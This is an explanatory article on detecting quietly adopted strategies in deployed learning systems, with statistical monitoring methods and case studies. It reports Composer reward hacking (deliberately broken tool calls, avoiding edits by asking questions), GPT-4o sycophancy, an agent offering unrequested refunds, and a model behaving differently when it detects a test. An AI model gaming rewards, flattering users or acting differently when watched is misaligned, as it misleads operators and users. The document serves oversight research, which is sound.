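# Detecting when a deployed learning system has quietly adopted a new strategy

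## How a deployed system comes to act on a new strategy

Many machine-learning systems keep changing after release. The maker of a coding assistant may adjust it every few hours in response to users' reactions. A customer-service agent may keep notes on past conversations and load them before the next one. A provider may replace the model that a company rents over the internet but keep the same name. In each case, the system can begin to pursue the same objective by different means, and the operator (the organization that runs it and answers for its conduct) may not be told. This is often harmless, but sometimes nobody would have approved the new means, and the operator's main measures still look as good as before.

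A *policy* is the rule, usually learned, that maps each situation to the probabilities of the system's actions. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, gives the policy of its coding model Composer as π(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁). This is the probability of the next action aᵢ, given the task x, all earlier actions a and their results y. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fix those probabilities, so strictly speaking almost any change to the weights makes a new policy.

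A *strategy* is a broad, recognizable pattern in the policy by which the system pursues its objective. For example, a coding agent might edit a file immediately, or it might follow a different strategy and ask the user a question first. An update may change billions of weights without changing any of the system's strategies. The boundaries between patterns aren't sharp, so an operator has to decide which ones matter enough to count as strategies (for trading firms, the European regulator has its own definition).

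A system has a new goal when the people in charge change its reward because priorities, regulations or safety limits have shifted. In *Position*, a paper on learning after deployment, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) list this as a separate source of change.

A gain in skill is hard to tell apart from a new strategy. When a coding model's average score rises, it may be solving problems that were out of its reach, or it may only be picking its most reliable approach more often. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly has the second effect. One check is to give the model K tries at each task and keep the best result. If the average rises while this best-of-K score stays flat, training has probably only changed how often the model uses approaches it already had. Cursor found that both scores rose for Composer 2. Changes in how often a model uses existing approaches matter most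 for detection, because its strategy can change without any new ability.

A software fault can also look like a new strategy from outside. In March 2026 Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning on every later turn as well, and the agent became forgetful, repetitive and odd in its choice of tools, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Training had not favored this behavior. It happened because the software around the model kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning.

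### What makes a change quiet

A change is quiet when no change log entry describes it and the headline score, the number the operator looks at first, stays the same or rises.

A public example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing did not stop the release. The company expected a subtle change and did not proactively announce it. Results generally looked good in offline tests and in a small A/B test, which compared users of the new version with users of the old one. Some expert testers had said the behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the favorable results. It completed the rollout on April 25 and began to withdraw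 the update on April 28.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, which OpenAI thinks probably amplified the shift. This is a mixed case because the reward had changed, and so, strictly speaking, had the goal, but nobody at OpenAI had intended to reward flattery.

Code completion shows how a score can improve in different ways. GitHub originally tuned its Copilot assistant for the highest acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers accept. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company later realized that this could favor a high volume of short, simple suggestions. It then began to optimize for other things too, such as how much accepted text stays in the code.

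Cursor's completion model, Tab, also changed its acceptance rate, but in a different way. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative to the same traffic, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), while the number of rejected ones fell. Cursor intended and announced this change, but anyone who watched only the acceptance rate could not have told whether the model was making fewer bad suggestions or had become much better at predicting code.

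### Four routes of change

The most direct way for a deployed system to come to act on a new strategy is through a change to its weights. Some operators turn live feedback into reward and update the model continually. Cursor's Tab model, for example, handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and collect the data for the next training step.

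Periodic retraining is slower and more common. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month and puts each through offline tests, use by its own staff and A/B experiments before it ships one. A company can see each step of this process but may not see the combined effect. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then merges them into one update. In the GPT-4o case, each adjustment had looked beneficial alone, but the company suspects that together they made the model more sycophantic.

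Behavior can also change while the weights stay fixed, because the context changes. Context means everything a model can read when it acts, including instructions, earlier messages and retrieved notes. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a simulated customer-service agent that stored its past cases and their ratings. Refunds had gone with high ratings, and the agent began to offer refunds that customers had not requested. In a simulation of 100 rounds the shift could be abrupt. Strictly, the policy is the same here: the notes are part of the situation, and the same weights map a new situation to new probabilities. An operator who sends the same request in March and in June will still see different conduct. (Drift within a single session is a related problem, which belongs with memory.)

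Finally, a supplier may change the model or another part of the system without the operator's knowledge. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep its messages short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss in performance, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. In March it had also lowered the default amount of reasoning, but it announced that change in the product. Because the caching bug and these two changes affected different users at different times, the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems.

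### The case for never stopping

An operator could close the first of these routes by freezing the weights, but Behdin and colleagues argue that this is a mistake in many deployments. Their argument applies when the system lacks the capacity, data or computing power to reach the best policy, and a reward signal is still available after release. They call this *measurable deployment*. Under these conditions, the best learner never settles on a final policy. A checkers program can stop learning once it has solved the game, but a ride-sharing system has to keep learning because each match moves a driver and so changes the next problem, demand shifts by hour and season, goals change, and events occur that weren't in the training data. If its policy is frozen, its performance declines until someone retrains it, then declines again.

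Behdin and colleagues address the obvious objection that a fixed policy is safer because its operator can test it exhaustively before release. They reply that conditions change anyway, so a fixed policy either degrades or needs human intervention, and both carry risks. This seems right, but it shows only that freezing a system does not make it safe, not that anyone can check a system that keeps changing. They quote Lyft's engineers, who used online learning to match drivers with riders, as saying that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult." For that reason, they recommend continual monitoring and a fallback policy. They also limit their claim to reward signals that an operator can trust, which is a major restriction.

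### Composer's two learned strategies

Cursor's coding agent is the best-documented case of that condition failing in a commercial product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on its users' reactions.

Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Cursor distills the users' responses into reward signals and uses them to update all the weights. It then tests the new version on its evaluation suites, including CursorBench, a private benchmark drawn from its own engineers' coding sessions. If there are no significant regressions, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours, so several versions can ship in a day.

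The speed is needed because the standard method for updating a policy from rewards works properly only on data that the same policy produced, so each update makes the old data stale. Real users also give a noisy signal. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an engineer at Fireworks, Cursor's infrastructure partner, explains that a simulated task can run 16 or 128 times from the same starting point, whereas a real request yields one attempt. Cursor therefore needs large batches of fresh data.

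The method worked in an A/B test on Composer 1.5. Composer's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3%.

Training had also produced two strategies that Cursor did not want. Both were reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward signal in ways its designers did not intend. Cursor has not published Composer's reward, but the simplified one that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give for Tab shows how such strategies can score well. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so showing nothing scores higher when p is below 25%. Cursor intended this for Tab, but in Composer two other actions turned out to be worth the same as showing nothing.

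The first was the broken tool call. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls in a set format, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so breaking a call carried no penalty. Using Tab's numbers, an honest attempt at a task with a 10% chance of success earns −0.15 on average, while a malformed call earns 0. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" that it could deliberately break calls on tasks it was likely to fail, but the training arithmetic is enough to explain the result without any such insight. On hard tasks, honest attempts mostly fail, so each update makes them less likely. Because probabilities must sum to one, other outputs become more likely, including malformed calls, and no example ever makes those calls less likely again. On easy tasks, honest attempts earn a positive reward and stay likely. Cursor fixed the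 problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as negative examples.

The second strategy Composer learned was to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Cursor does want Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, so this strategy is much harder to spot than a malformed call, because any single question can look appropriate. Tab's reward stops favoring silence once the chance of acceptance passes 25%, but Composer's incentive to avoid editing never reversed, because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function. They write that the rate of editing falls precipitously if nothing is done.

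A strategy like this can raise a quality score. Suppose that 80 of 100 requests require routine edits, 90% of which persist, and 20 require risky edits, 40% of which persist. An agent that attempts every edit has a persistence rate of 80%. An agent that asks a question instead in the 20 risky cases has 72 surviving edits out of 80, so its persistence rate is 90% even though it does less of the work. These numbers are hypothetical, and nothing in Cursor's account connects its actual A/B gains to either strategy, but the example shows why persistence alone would be a poor way to detect such a strategy.

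Cursor says it caught the second strategy through monitoring, and it provides a chart of Composer's edit percentage over time. It then modified the reward function to stabilize the behavior. The edit rate measures how the agent works rather than the quality of its work, which is probably why it was useful here. Cursor also watches for similar patterns during Composer's initial training. According to its technical report, some versions left long stretches of reasoning in code comments or stopped using any tool except the terminal, and the company adds further rewards when it sees such behavior.

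Jackson and colleagues are fairly optimistic. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users who want their work done are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. The argument has some merit, but it depends on users complaining and on their complaints reaching the training data. In the first case, Cursor's own filter had discarded the evidence, and in OpenAI's A/B test, users seemed to like the flattering version.

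The account also omits details that other operators would want, including how long either behavior lasted, how many checkpoints had it, and how many users encountered it. It gives no information on how Cursor discovered the broken tool calls, what level of editing prompted action in the second case, or what happened to the CursorBench score in the meantime. If every checkpoint went through the evaluations as described, the ones with these behaviors passed. The A/B results have no sample sizes, margins of error, or dates to show whether the tests came before or after the fixes.

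### What an operator can see

Cursor could look at everything, since it trains the model, serves it and owns the editor. Most operators have less.

| Kind of access | What it contains | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Answers and actions on inputs that the operator chooses | Anyone who can use the system |
| Logs | Live requests, tool calls and user reactions | The operator, for its own traffic |
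| Log probabilities | The logarithm of the probability the model gives to a possible next token | Whoever hosts the model, and customers of some suppliers |
| Weights and activations | The learned numbers, and the numbers inside the network while it processes an input | The developer, or anyone who runs an open model |
| Memory files | Notes that the system stores and later reads back | The operator of an agent with memory |
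| Update records | Which checkpoint, prompt and settings were in service, and when | The developer, and customers if the supplier publishes them |

Deeper access to a model does not always give clearer evidence of a change. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, says in the Sequoia Capital interview that the same model version can give slightly, and sometimes very, different log probabilities for the same tokens. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the result. In models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks, a tiny rounding difference can switch the token to a different sub-network, which makes the difference in the result much larger. A shift in log probabilities is therefore weak evidence of a new version until the operator knows how much they normally vary. Testing the model's outputs on chosen inputs can also mislead. Cassano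 says that a model can sometimes detect a simulated environment and behave differently there than in production, which is a reason to keep live logs as well.

Of the items in the table, update records probably take the least effort to keep, and they are the easiest to lose. Behdin and colleagues advise operators to treat checkpoints as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts." An operator who took that literally and kept no old checkpoints would have nothing to compare the current one with.

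### Baselines, false alarms and power

Nearly all detection works by comparing the system's present behavior with that of an earlier version or period, called the *baseline*. *Drift* is a measured change from the baseline, whatever the cause.

Suppose an operator tracks how often its coding agent answers a request with a question. Under the baseline version, the true share is 10%. The operator samples 1,000 requests from that version and 1,000 from the one now in service. The two samples will differ a little by chance even if nothing has changed, so the operator sets a threshold that chance alone crosses in only 5% of comparisons, which is the *false alarm rate*. *Statistical power* is the probability that the test detects a real change of a given size. Here power reaches 80% when the true share rises to about 14%, so the *minimum detectable drift*, the smallest change the test would detect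 with 80% probability, is about four percentage points. The test would detect a rise from 10% to 11% only about one time in nine. Detecting that rise with 80% power would require roughly 15,000 requests from each version.

Frequent updates make this worse. A system that ships every five hours goes through about 34 versions a week, and at a 5% false alarm rate this one measure would raise one or two alarms a week even if nothing was wrong. The choice of baseline can matter as much as the sample size. If the share of questions rises from 10% by one point with each version, a test of 1,000 requests against the previous version will miss each step about eight times in nine. The same test against the version from four updates earlier, less than a day back, has about an 80% chance of detecting the four-point rise.

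## Watching live behavior and separating a new policy from new circumstances

When a coding agent's edit rate falls, as Composer's did, the agent may have begun to avoid edits, or its users may have begun to send requests that call for fewer of them. The rate alone can't settle which, because it combines the policy with the traffic:

rate(a) = Σₛ d(s) π(a | s)

Here d(s) is the share of requests that present situation s, and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in that situation. Multiplying the two and summing over all situations gives the overall rate of action a.

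Suppose easy requests make up 70% of traffic and the agent edits a file in 90% of them. The other 30% are hard requests, and the agent edits a file in 60% of those. The overall rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 81%. It would fall to 75% either if traffic became half easy and half hard while the policy stayed the same, or if traffic stayed the same and the agent edited a file in only 40% of hard requests.

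| What changed | Share of hard requests | Edit rate, easy | Edit rate, hard | Overall rate | Rate reweighted to old traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 90% | 60% | 81% | 81% |
| Traffic | 50% | 90% | 60% | 75% | 81% |
| Policy | 30% | 90% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Both | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% | 75% |

To tell these cases apart, an operator can stratify, which means calculating the rate separately for each kind of request. If only the traffic has changed, neither rate changes, but a change in policy moves at least one of them. With hundreds of kinds of request, it helps to have a single number. The operator can get one by reweighting, which multiplies today's rate for each kind of request by that kind's share of the old traffic and adds up the results. The last column of the table shows this reweighted rate, which changes only when the policy changes.

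If the policy and the traffic change at once, there is no unique way to divide the 16 lost points between them. The policy change accounts for 6 points on the old traffic (81 to 75) but 10 on the new traffic (75 to 65), because the new traffic contains more of the requests that the agent now treats differently.

Both methods assume that the mix of requests within each category stays the same, but it often changes. Suppose half of the hard requests are moderately hard, with an edit rate of 80%, and half are very hard, with a rate of 40%. If the moderately hard ones stop coming, the rate for hard requests drops from 60% to 40%, which looks like a change in policy. The operator also has to sort requests using only what was known before the agent acted. If it labels a request hard because the agent failed to finish it, a change in policy will look like a change in traffic.

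An operator can avoid the need for perfect categories by running a frozen copy of the old version on the same requests, without showing its answers to users. In the example just given, the old version would also edit only 40% of the hard requests, which would show that the requests had changed. If it still edited 60% of them, the policy must have changed. The copy must have the same instructions, tools and retrieved notes as the live system. Running it takes extra computing power, but a sample of requests is usually enough. The comparison is most reliable for the first action in a session. After that, the user has been replying to the new version, and the old one might never have brought the conversation to the same point.

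### Testing after every request

The tests in the previous section compare two batches of a fixed size, but live requests arrive one at a time, and an operator will want to check the results constantly. Someone who recalculates an ordinary 5% test after every request and stops at the first significant result is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, lets an operator check the results after every request. It compares two hypotheses, here an edit rate of 81% and one of 75%. For each request, the test divides the probability of the result at 75% by its probability at 81%, and adds the logarithm of that ratio, called the log likelihood ratio, to a running total. An edit adds ln(0.75/0.81) = −0.077, and a request without an edit adds ln(0.25/0.19) = +0.274. For a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the operator concludes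 that the rate has fallen if the total reaches about 2.77, and that it hasn't if the total reaches about −1.56. This takes roughly 175 requests on average if the rate has fallen and 130 if it hasn't. A one-sided test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates needs about 280.

A deployed system doesn't fit this test very well, because it keeps running after the test has reached a verdict and may change later. If the operator simply let the total run on, months of normal behavior would push it far below zero, and a real change would take a long time to bring it back. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) method solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

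Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log likelihood ratio of request t)

The operator raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. While the true rate is 81%, the average step is 0.81 × (−0.077) + 0.19 × 0.274 ≈ −0.0102, so S stays near zero. When the rate falls to 75%, the average step becomes 0.75 × (−0.077) + 0.25 × 0.274 ≈ +0.0109, and S begins to climb. It takes about 13.8 / 0.0109 ≈ 1,270 requests to reach a threshold of 13.8. This estimate is slightly high because S cannot fall below zero, and a finer approximation gives about 1,200.

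The threshold also limits false alarms. If nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio accumulated from any given starting request averages 1, and its chance of ever reaching a value c is at most 1/c. A log threshold of 13.8 corresponds to c = e^13.8, or about 985,000. Every request is a possible new start, so false alarms are on average at least about a million requests apart.

That guarantee is very cautious here. By a standard approximation, the actual average is nearer 100 million requests, because most starting points repeat almost the same evidence. An operator content with one false alarm per million requests could use a threshold of about 9.1, which shortens the average delay to about 760 requests. This threshold is worth checking by simulation first, because the calculation treats requests as independent, and requests from one user or session usually aren't.

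CUSUM works best for the change it was set up to find. With the threshold at 13.8, a fall to 65% takes about 300 requests to detect, but a fall to 78% takes about 8,000, because the upward and downward steps nearly cancel. It also doesn't distinguish a change in policy from a change in traffic, since either can lower the overall rate. Both problems shrink if the operator runs it on hard requests alone. A fall from 60% to 40% has an average step of 0.081, so the alarm comes after about 170 hard requests, or about 570 requests in all. A shift in traffic toward hard requests would not set it off.

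All this assumes that the operator can write down the probabilities before and after the change. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a method that doesn't require this. An e-detector is a nonnegative running score M. If nothing has changed, the average value of M at any stopping time is at most the average number of observations up to then. So if the operator stops when M reaches a million and nothing has changed, the average wait is at least a million observations. This guarantee holds however often the operator looks, and it doesn't require independent data. Shin and colleagues construct e-detectors for bounded measurements, among others, so an operator could monitor a quality grade between 0 and 1 without knowing how the grades are distributed.

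The operator builds the score by starting a new betting-style test at each observation, to cover a change at that point, and combining the results. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that each basic CUSUM-type e-detector needs only constant memory and computation, and that a weighted mixture of them can cover changes of unknown size. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors are the first procedures for many problems of this kind that provably limit how often false alarms occur.

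*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) distinguishes detectors that guarantee an average time between false alarms from detectors that limit the probability of ever raising one. The second kind often takes longer to detect a real change. The first kind seems better for an operator who investigates each alarm and then restarts the monitor. The second makes more sense if an alarm automatically withdraws a product.

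### Detecting a switch in another agent's strategy

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several learning systems act in the same environment, have studied a similar problem: how an agent can detect that another agent has switched strategy when it may see only the other's actions. Some earlier methods had the agent watch for a drop in its own reward, which doesn't help when reward is sparse. Others tracked how badly the other agent's actions fitted an assumed policy, but included no explicit way to keep ordinary randomness from accumulating into a false alarm.

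Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, filled that gap with a method called OPS-DeMo. It keeps a bank of policies that the other agent might follow and a running error for each. When the agent takes action a in situation s, the observed error for a policy is 1 − π(a | s), so an unlikely action counts as a large error. The method then subtracts an allowance for chance:

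allowance = α × Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + (1 − α) × (n − 1)/n

The first sum is the expected error of an agent that follows the policy, where pⱼ is the probability of action j. The second term is the expected error of an agent that picks among the n actions at random. The strictness α is between 0 and 1. The running error stays between zero and a threshold. If the error of the currently assumed policy reaches the threshold, the method flags a switch, takes the policy with the smallest running error as the new assumed policy, and halves that policy's error to avoid immediately flagging another switch.

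For example, suppose a policy chooses one action 70% of the time and three others 10% each. The expected error is 0.48 for this policy and 0.75 for random choice, and with α = 0.9 the allowance is 0.507. The running error falls by an average of 0.027 per action while the agent follows the policy, and rises by an average of 0.243 per action if the agent starts to choose at random.

This method is close to CUSUM but uses a different score. It also accounts for changing circumstances, because it compares each action with what the policy would do in the same situation. An operator who has kept old checkpoints and can read their action probabilities could use those checkpoints as the bank.

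Mridul and colleagues tested OPS-DeMo on a 10 × 10 grid where two predators chase two prey. One predator switched targets every 100 steps, and the other had to work out which prey its partner was chasing. Over 25 runs of 1,000 episodes, the predator with OPS-DeMo earned an average reward of 89.97 per episode. A predator trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, earned 60.14 without any way to detect switches. Rewards also varied less with OPS-DeMo, with a standard deviation of 18.8 compared with 53.0 for PPO alone. A stricter setting identified the partner's policy more accurately but risked more false alarms.

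The test was an easy one. The partner had just two policies, both were in the bank, and switches were fairly rare. Mridul and colleagues compared the method only with plain PPO, and they report neither a false alarm rate nor an average delay. They left policies outside the bank to future work, and a deployed system that has found a new strategy is exactly that case. (Work on e-detectors, which has continued into 2026, is more relevant here because it doesn't need a description of the new behavior.)

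Another weakness of the score is that it treats any policy outside the bank as random choice. Suppose the agent in the example begins to choose its favorite action 90% of the time instead of 70%. Its average error drops from 0.48 to 0.36, so the running error stays near zero and never triggers an alarm. Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly produces changes of this kind. A CUSUM tuned to detect a rise from 70% to 90%, with a threshold of 13.8, would catch it in about 120 actions.

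### Dating a change from outside: German petrol stations

Economists have tried to detect a change of strategy with even less access. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2021), Assad, Clark and colleagues wanted to find out which German petrol stations had started using pricing algorithms, and when. Neither the stations nor the software companies would say. But German stations must report every price change in real time, so the researchers had minute-by-minute prices for about 16,000 stations from 2016 to 2018.

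The researchers chose three weekly measures of how a station sets prices: the number of price changes per day, their average size, and the time it takes to respond to a rival's change. For each station and measure, they used regressions that controlled for the price of crude oil to test every eligible week as a possible break, and kept the week with the strongest one. Testing many weeks makes it more likely that at least one will show a large break by chance, so the test uses a higher critical value than usual. They counted a station as an adopter if its best break dates for at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. They found 3,323 adopters, over half with break dates in the spring or summer of 2017, when trade publications reported that the software had become widely available.

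Next they estimated the effect on margins (the retail price minus tax and the wholesale price). They predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted, because stations that choose to adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect margins. On this estimate, adoption raised margins by 0.8 cents per liter, or about 9%. It did not significantly raise average margins at stations with no competitor in their postal code. In places with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by 3.2 cents, or 38%, if both did.

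The increase was also slow. In the first year after both stations had adopted, the change was not significant at the 5% level, and after that the increase was 3.9 cents. Assad and colleagues interpret this as algorithms gradually learning not to compete. A station has little to gain from cutting its price if it expects an immediate response, and where both stations had adopted, the chance that one would match the other's cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. There was no similar change for price increases.

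In the first six months after both stations adopted, the chance of a quick response to a price cut had already risen by a statistically significant 6 points, while the effect on margins was not yet distinguishable from zero. Someone who watched how these stations set prices could have noticed a change well before someone who watched only margins.

A break in one measure is almost no evidence of adoption here, since 12,919 of 13,022 stations had a significant break in the number of price changes. Identifying adopters therefore depends on breaks in two measures falling close together. About 109 weeks were eligible, so two unrelated breaks would fall within four weeks of each other about 8% of the time. For a station with breaks in all three measures, the chance of at least one such match is over 20%. If nearly every station also had a break in the size of its price changes, coincidence could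 produce roughly half of the 3,323 adopters.

The clustering in 2017 is also weaker support than it looks. Across all stations, whether or not they were labeled adopters, nearly half of the breaks in the number of price changes fell in the same spring and summer. Something clearly happened in the market then, but the timing doesn't show which stations had new software. But random mislabeling would not easily create a link between the adopter label and margins that appears only where two labeled stations compete. The margin results also held up when Assad and colleagues narrowed the window to two weeks.

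The 38% figure is imprecise. Only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets had two adopters, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10% to 66%. There is also some doubt about the software. The researchers chose their measures to match what one vendor, a2i Systems, promised its customers. A trade magazine had reported that a2i's product was available in Germany, but a2i later told the researchers that it had never been active there.

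The main pattern held in later versions of the study, which used different measures. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, describe a version with four measures, in which responses to oil-price and weather shocks replaced the size of price changes. In that version, about 20% of stations counted as adopters, and the average effect on margins rose to about 15%. In the published article, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) report that margins in markets with two or three stations increased only if all the stations adopted. The pattern is therefore fairly robust, but the size of the average effect depends on how one dates adoption.

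Swedish data provide a partial check because the adoption dates are known. Friberg (2024), in *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader*, a report for the Swedish Competition Authority, studied the few stations where one chain had switched on AI pricing. These stations began changing prices much more often, which supports the idea that adoption leaves a visible break. But the changes became smaller, whereas in Germany the average change grew slightly after a break, from 2.7 to 2.9 cents. Margins at the Swedish AI stations were somewhat lower than at comparable stations, although Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, adds that the AI stations charged relatively more during the afternoon peak.

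This doesn't refute the German result, which appeared only where algorithms competed with each other and only after a year. Friberg's more serious objection is that many of the German stations may have been using fixed rules rather than AI. In Sweden, stations with rule-based software also responded to price cuts faster than stations with manual pricing, so a fast response doesn't prove that the software is learning. The German evidence seems strong enough to conclude that many stations changed how they set prices and that margins rose where two neighboring stations had both changed. It is much weaker evidence that an algorithm discovered a new strategy after installation.

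The method also needs data from both sides of a break, and it excludes the first and last 15% of the period, or about 23 weeks at each end. An operator could therefore use it to investigate an old change but not to detect one from last week.

### Where live monitoring fails

Every method so far requires someone to choose what to measure. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reviewed what experts could check in AI systems bought by governments. It found that monitoring a given metric is relatively easy, but that detecting subtle harms from a system that learns in use, while still doing well on its reward, was an unsolved problem. Its example is a self-driving car that starts to pass closer to pedestrians or to take more residential streets where children may be playing. Either change might not cause an accident for a long time, and a monitor of accidents or journey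 times would miss both.

Adding more measures helps only up to a point. Shen and colleagues note that monitoring many metrics produces more errors for engineers to deal with. If each of 50 measures gives a false alarm once per million requests, the operator will get one about every 20,000 requests. A short list of actions that would be worrying in themselves is probably more useful than a long list of whatever the logs contain.

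Averages also hide rare cases. Suppose an agent deletes files without asking in 1% of requests, and one request in every thousand involves a customer's only backup. After an update, it deletes files in half of those backup requests. The overall rate rises from 1% to just under 1.05%, and a CUSUM designed for that rise, with the threshold at 13.8, would need over a million requests to detect it. A separate CUSUM for backup requests would need about nine of them, or about 9,000 requests in total. The operator can therefore manage rare cases it has thought of beforehand, but more traffic is unlikely to help much with the others.

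The hardest problem is that a system changes its own circumstances. The formula at the start of this section treats d(s), the traffic, as separate from the policy, but users respond to what the system does. In the earlier example, the agent now edits only 40% of hard requests. If users responded by bringing it less hard work, so that hard requests fell from 30% of traffic to 10%, the overall edit rate would become 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 85%. This is higher than the original 81%, even though the agent has become less likely to make edits on hard requests.

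Stratifying still reveals the fall from 60% to 40%, as long as enough hard requests remain and the users who still send them resemble those who left. The frozen copy is less useful than before, because the requests that would have shown the difference no longer arrive. On the new traffic, it would edit 87% of requests, compared with 85% for the live version. Old traffic isn't a fair test either, since it came from users who were responding to the old version. The petrol stations presented a similar difficulty. Their margin gains depended on how a rival's algorithm responded, and replaying old prices through the new software would not have reproduced that response.

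Some recommender systems change what their users want, and so change the traffic they receive. When a system affects its own traffic, the most reliable remedy is to keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old version, so that each version receives the traffic it creates. The operator can then compare the two groups' total outcomes, including how many hard requests each group still sends.

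## Asking the same questions again: behavioral drift tests

Live traffic is a poor basis for comparing two versions of a system because the mix of inputs changes, sometimes in response to the system itself. An operator can avoid this problem by giving both versions the same test questions, with the same instructions and settings. Then d(s), the share of each situation in the previous section's formula, is the same for both, and any difference in how often they take an action must come from the policy or from chance.

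In an early comparison of this kind, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that they also checked how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, finding rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. According to Kaplan, most later work on drift lacks this kind of error analysis, so readers can't tell whether a reported change is larger than the noise.

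### How the comparison works

A drift test needs several answers to each question, because language models vary their answers even at temperature 0, where they should always pick the most probable next token. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to two small models at this setting. Distinct answers made up 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, so GPT-4o mini typically gave five to seven different answers to the same prompt. When Nicholson reworded the prompts slightly, the shares rose to 57% and 27%. This measure counts every change in wording, so it overstates how often the meaning changed.

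The operator samples several answers to each question and passes them to a scorer, usually another language model, which sorts them into fixed categories such as "refuses" and "complies." The scorer makes mistakes, but most of them cancel out if the same scorer grades both versions of the model. For the same reason, it doesn't have to be more capable than the model it grades. It will still miss a change that appears only in behavior it can't recognize.

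The next step is to pair the results by question. Some questions elicit a behavior far more often than others, whichever version answers them, and subtracting one version's rate from the other's on each question removes that variation. If dᵢ is the difference on question i, and there are n questions, then

drift = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

standard error = (standard deviation of the dᵢ) / √n

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

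The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which gives a two-sided test a 5% false alarm rate, and 0.84, which gives it 80% power. If the differences across 30 questions have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error is 2.7 points and the minimum detectable drift is 2.8 times that, or 7.7 points. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

Test designers often write several paraphrases of each question so that the result doesn't depend on one choice of words. But if a model answers one paraphrase badly, it will probably answer the others badly too, so six paraphrases aren't six independent pieces of evidence. Kaplan therefore resamples whole questions, drawing 30 at random from the original 30, allowing repeats and keeping all the paraphrases of a question together, and then recalculates the drift. This is repeated 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of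 the results form the confidence interval. In Kaplan's data, the correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance by up to three, so in the worst case 360 answers held only as much information as 120 independent ones.

### A test that stops when the evidence is strong enough

With a fixed set of questions, an operator has to collect every answer even when the first few dozen make the change obvious. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that runs one prompt at a time and can stop at any point. It requires only query access to both versions of the model and a scorer that rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity.

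Let P be the distribution of scores for the baseline version and P′ the distribution for the current one. The test compares two hypotheses:

H₀: D(P, P′) ≤ ε

H₁: D(P, P′) > ε

Here ε is the tolerance, the amount of change that the operator is willing to ignore, and D is the distance between the distributions:

D(P, P′) = the maximum over φ of E[φ(b) − φ(b′)]

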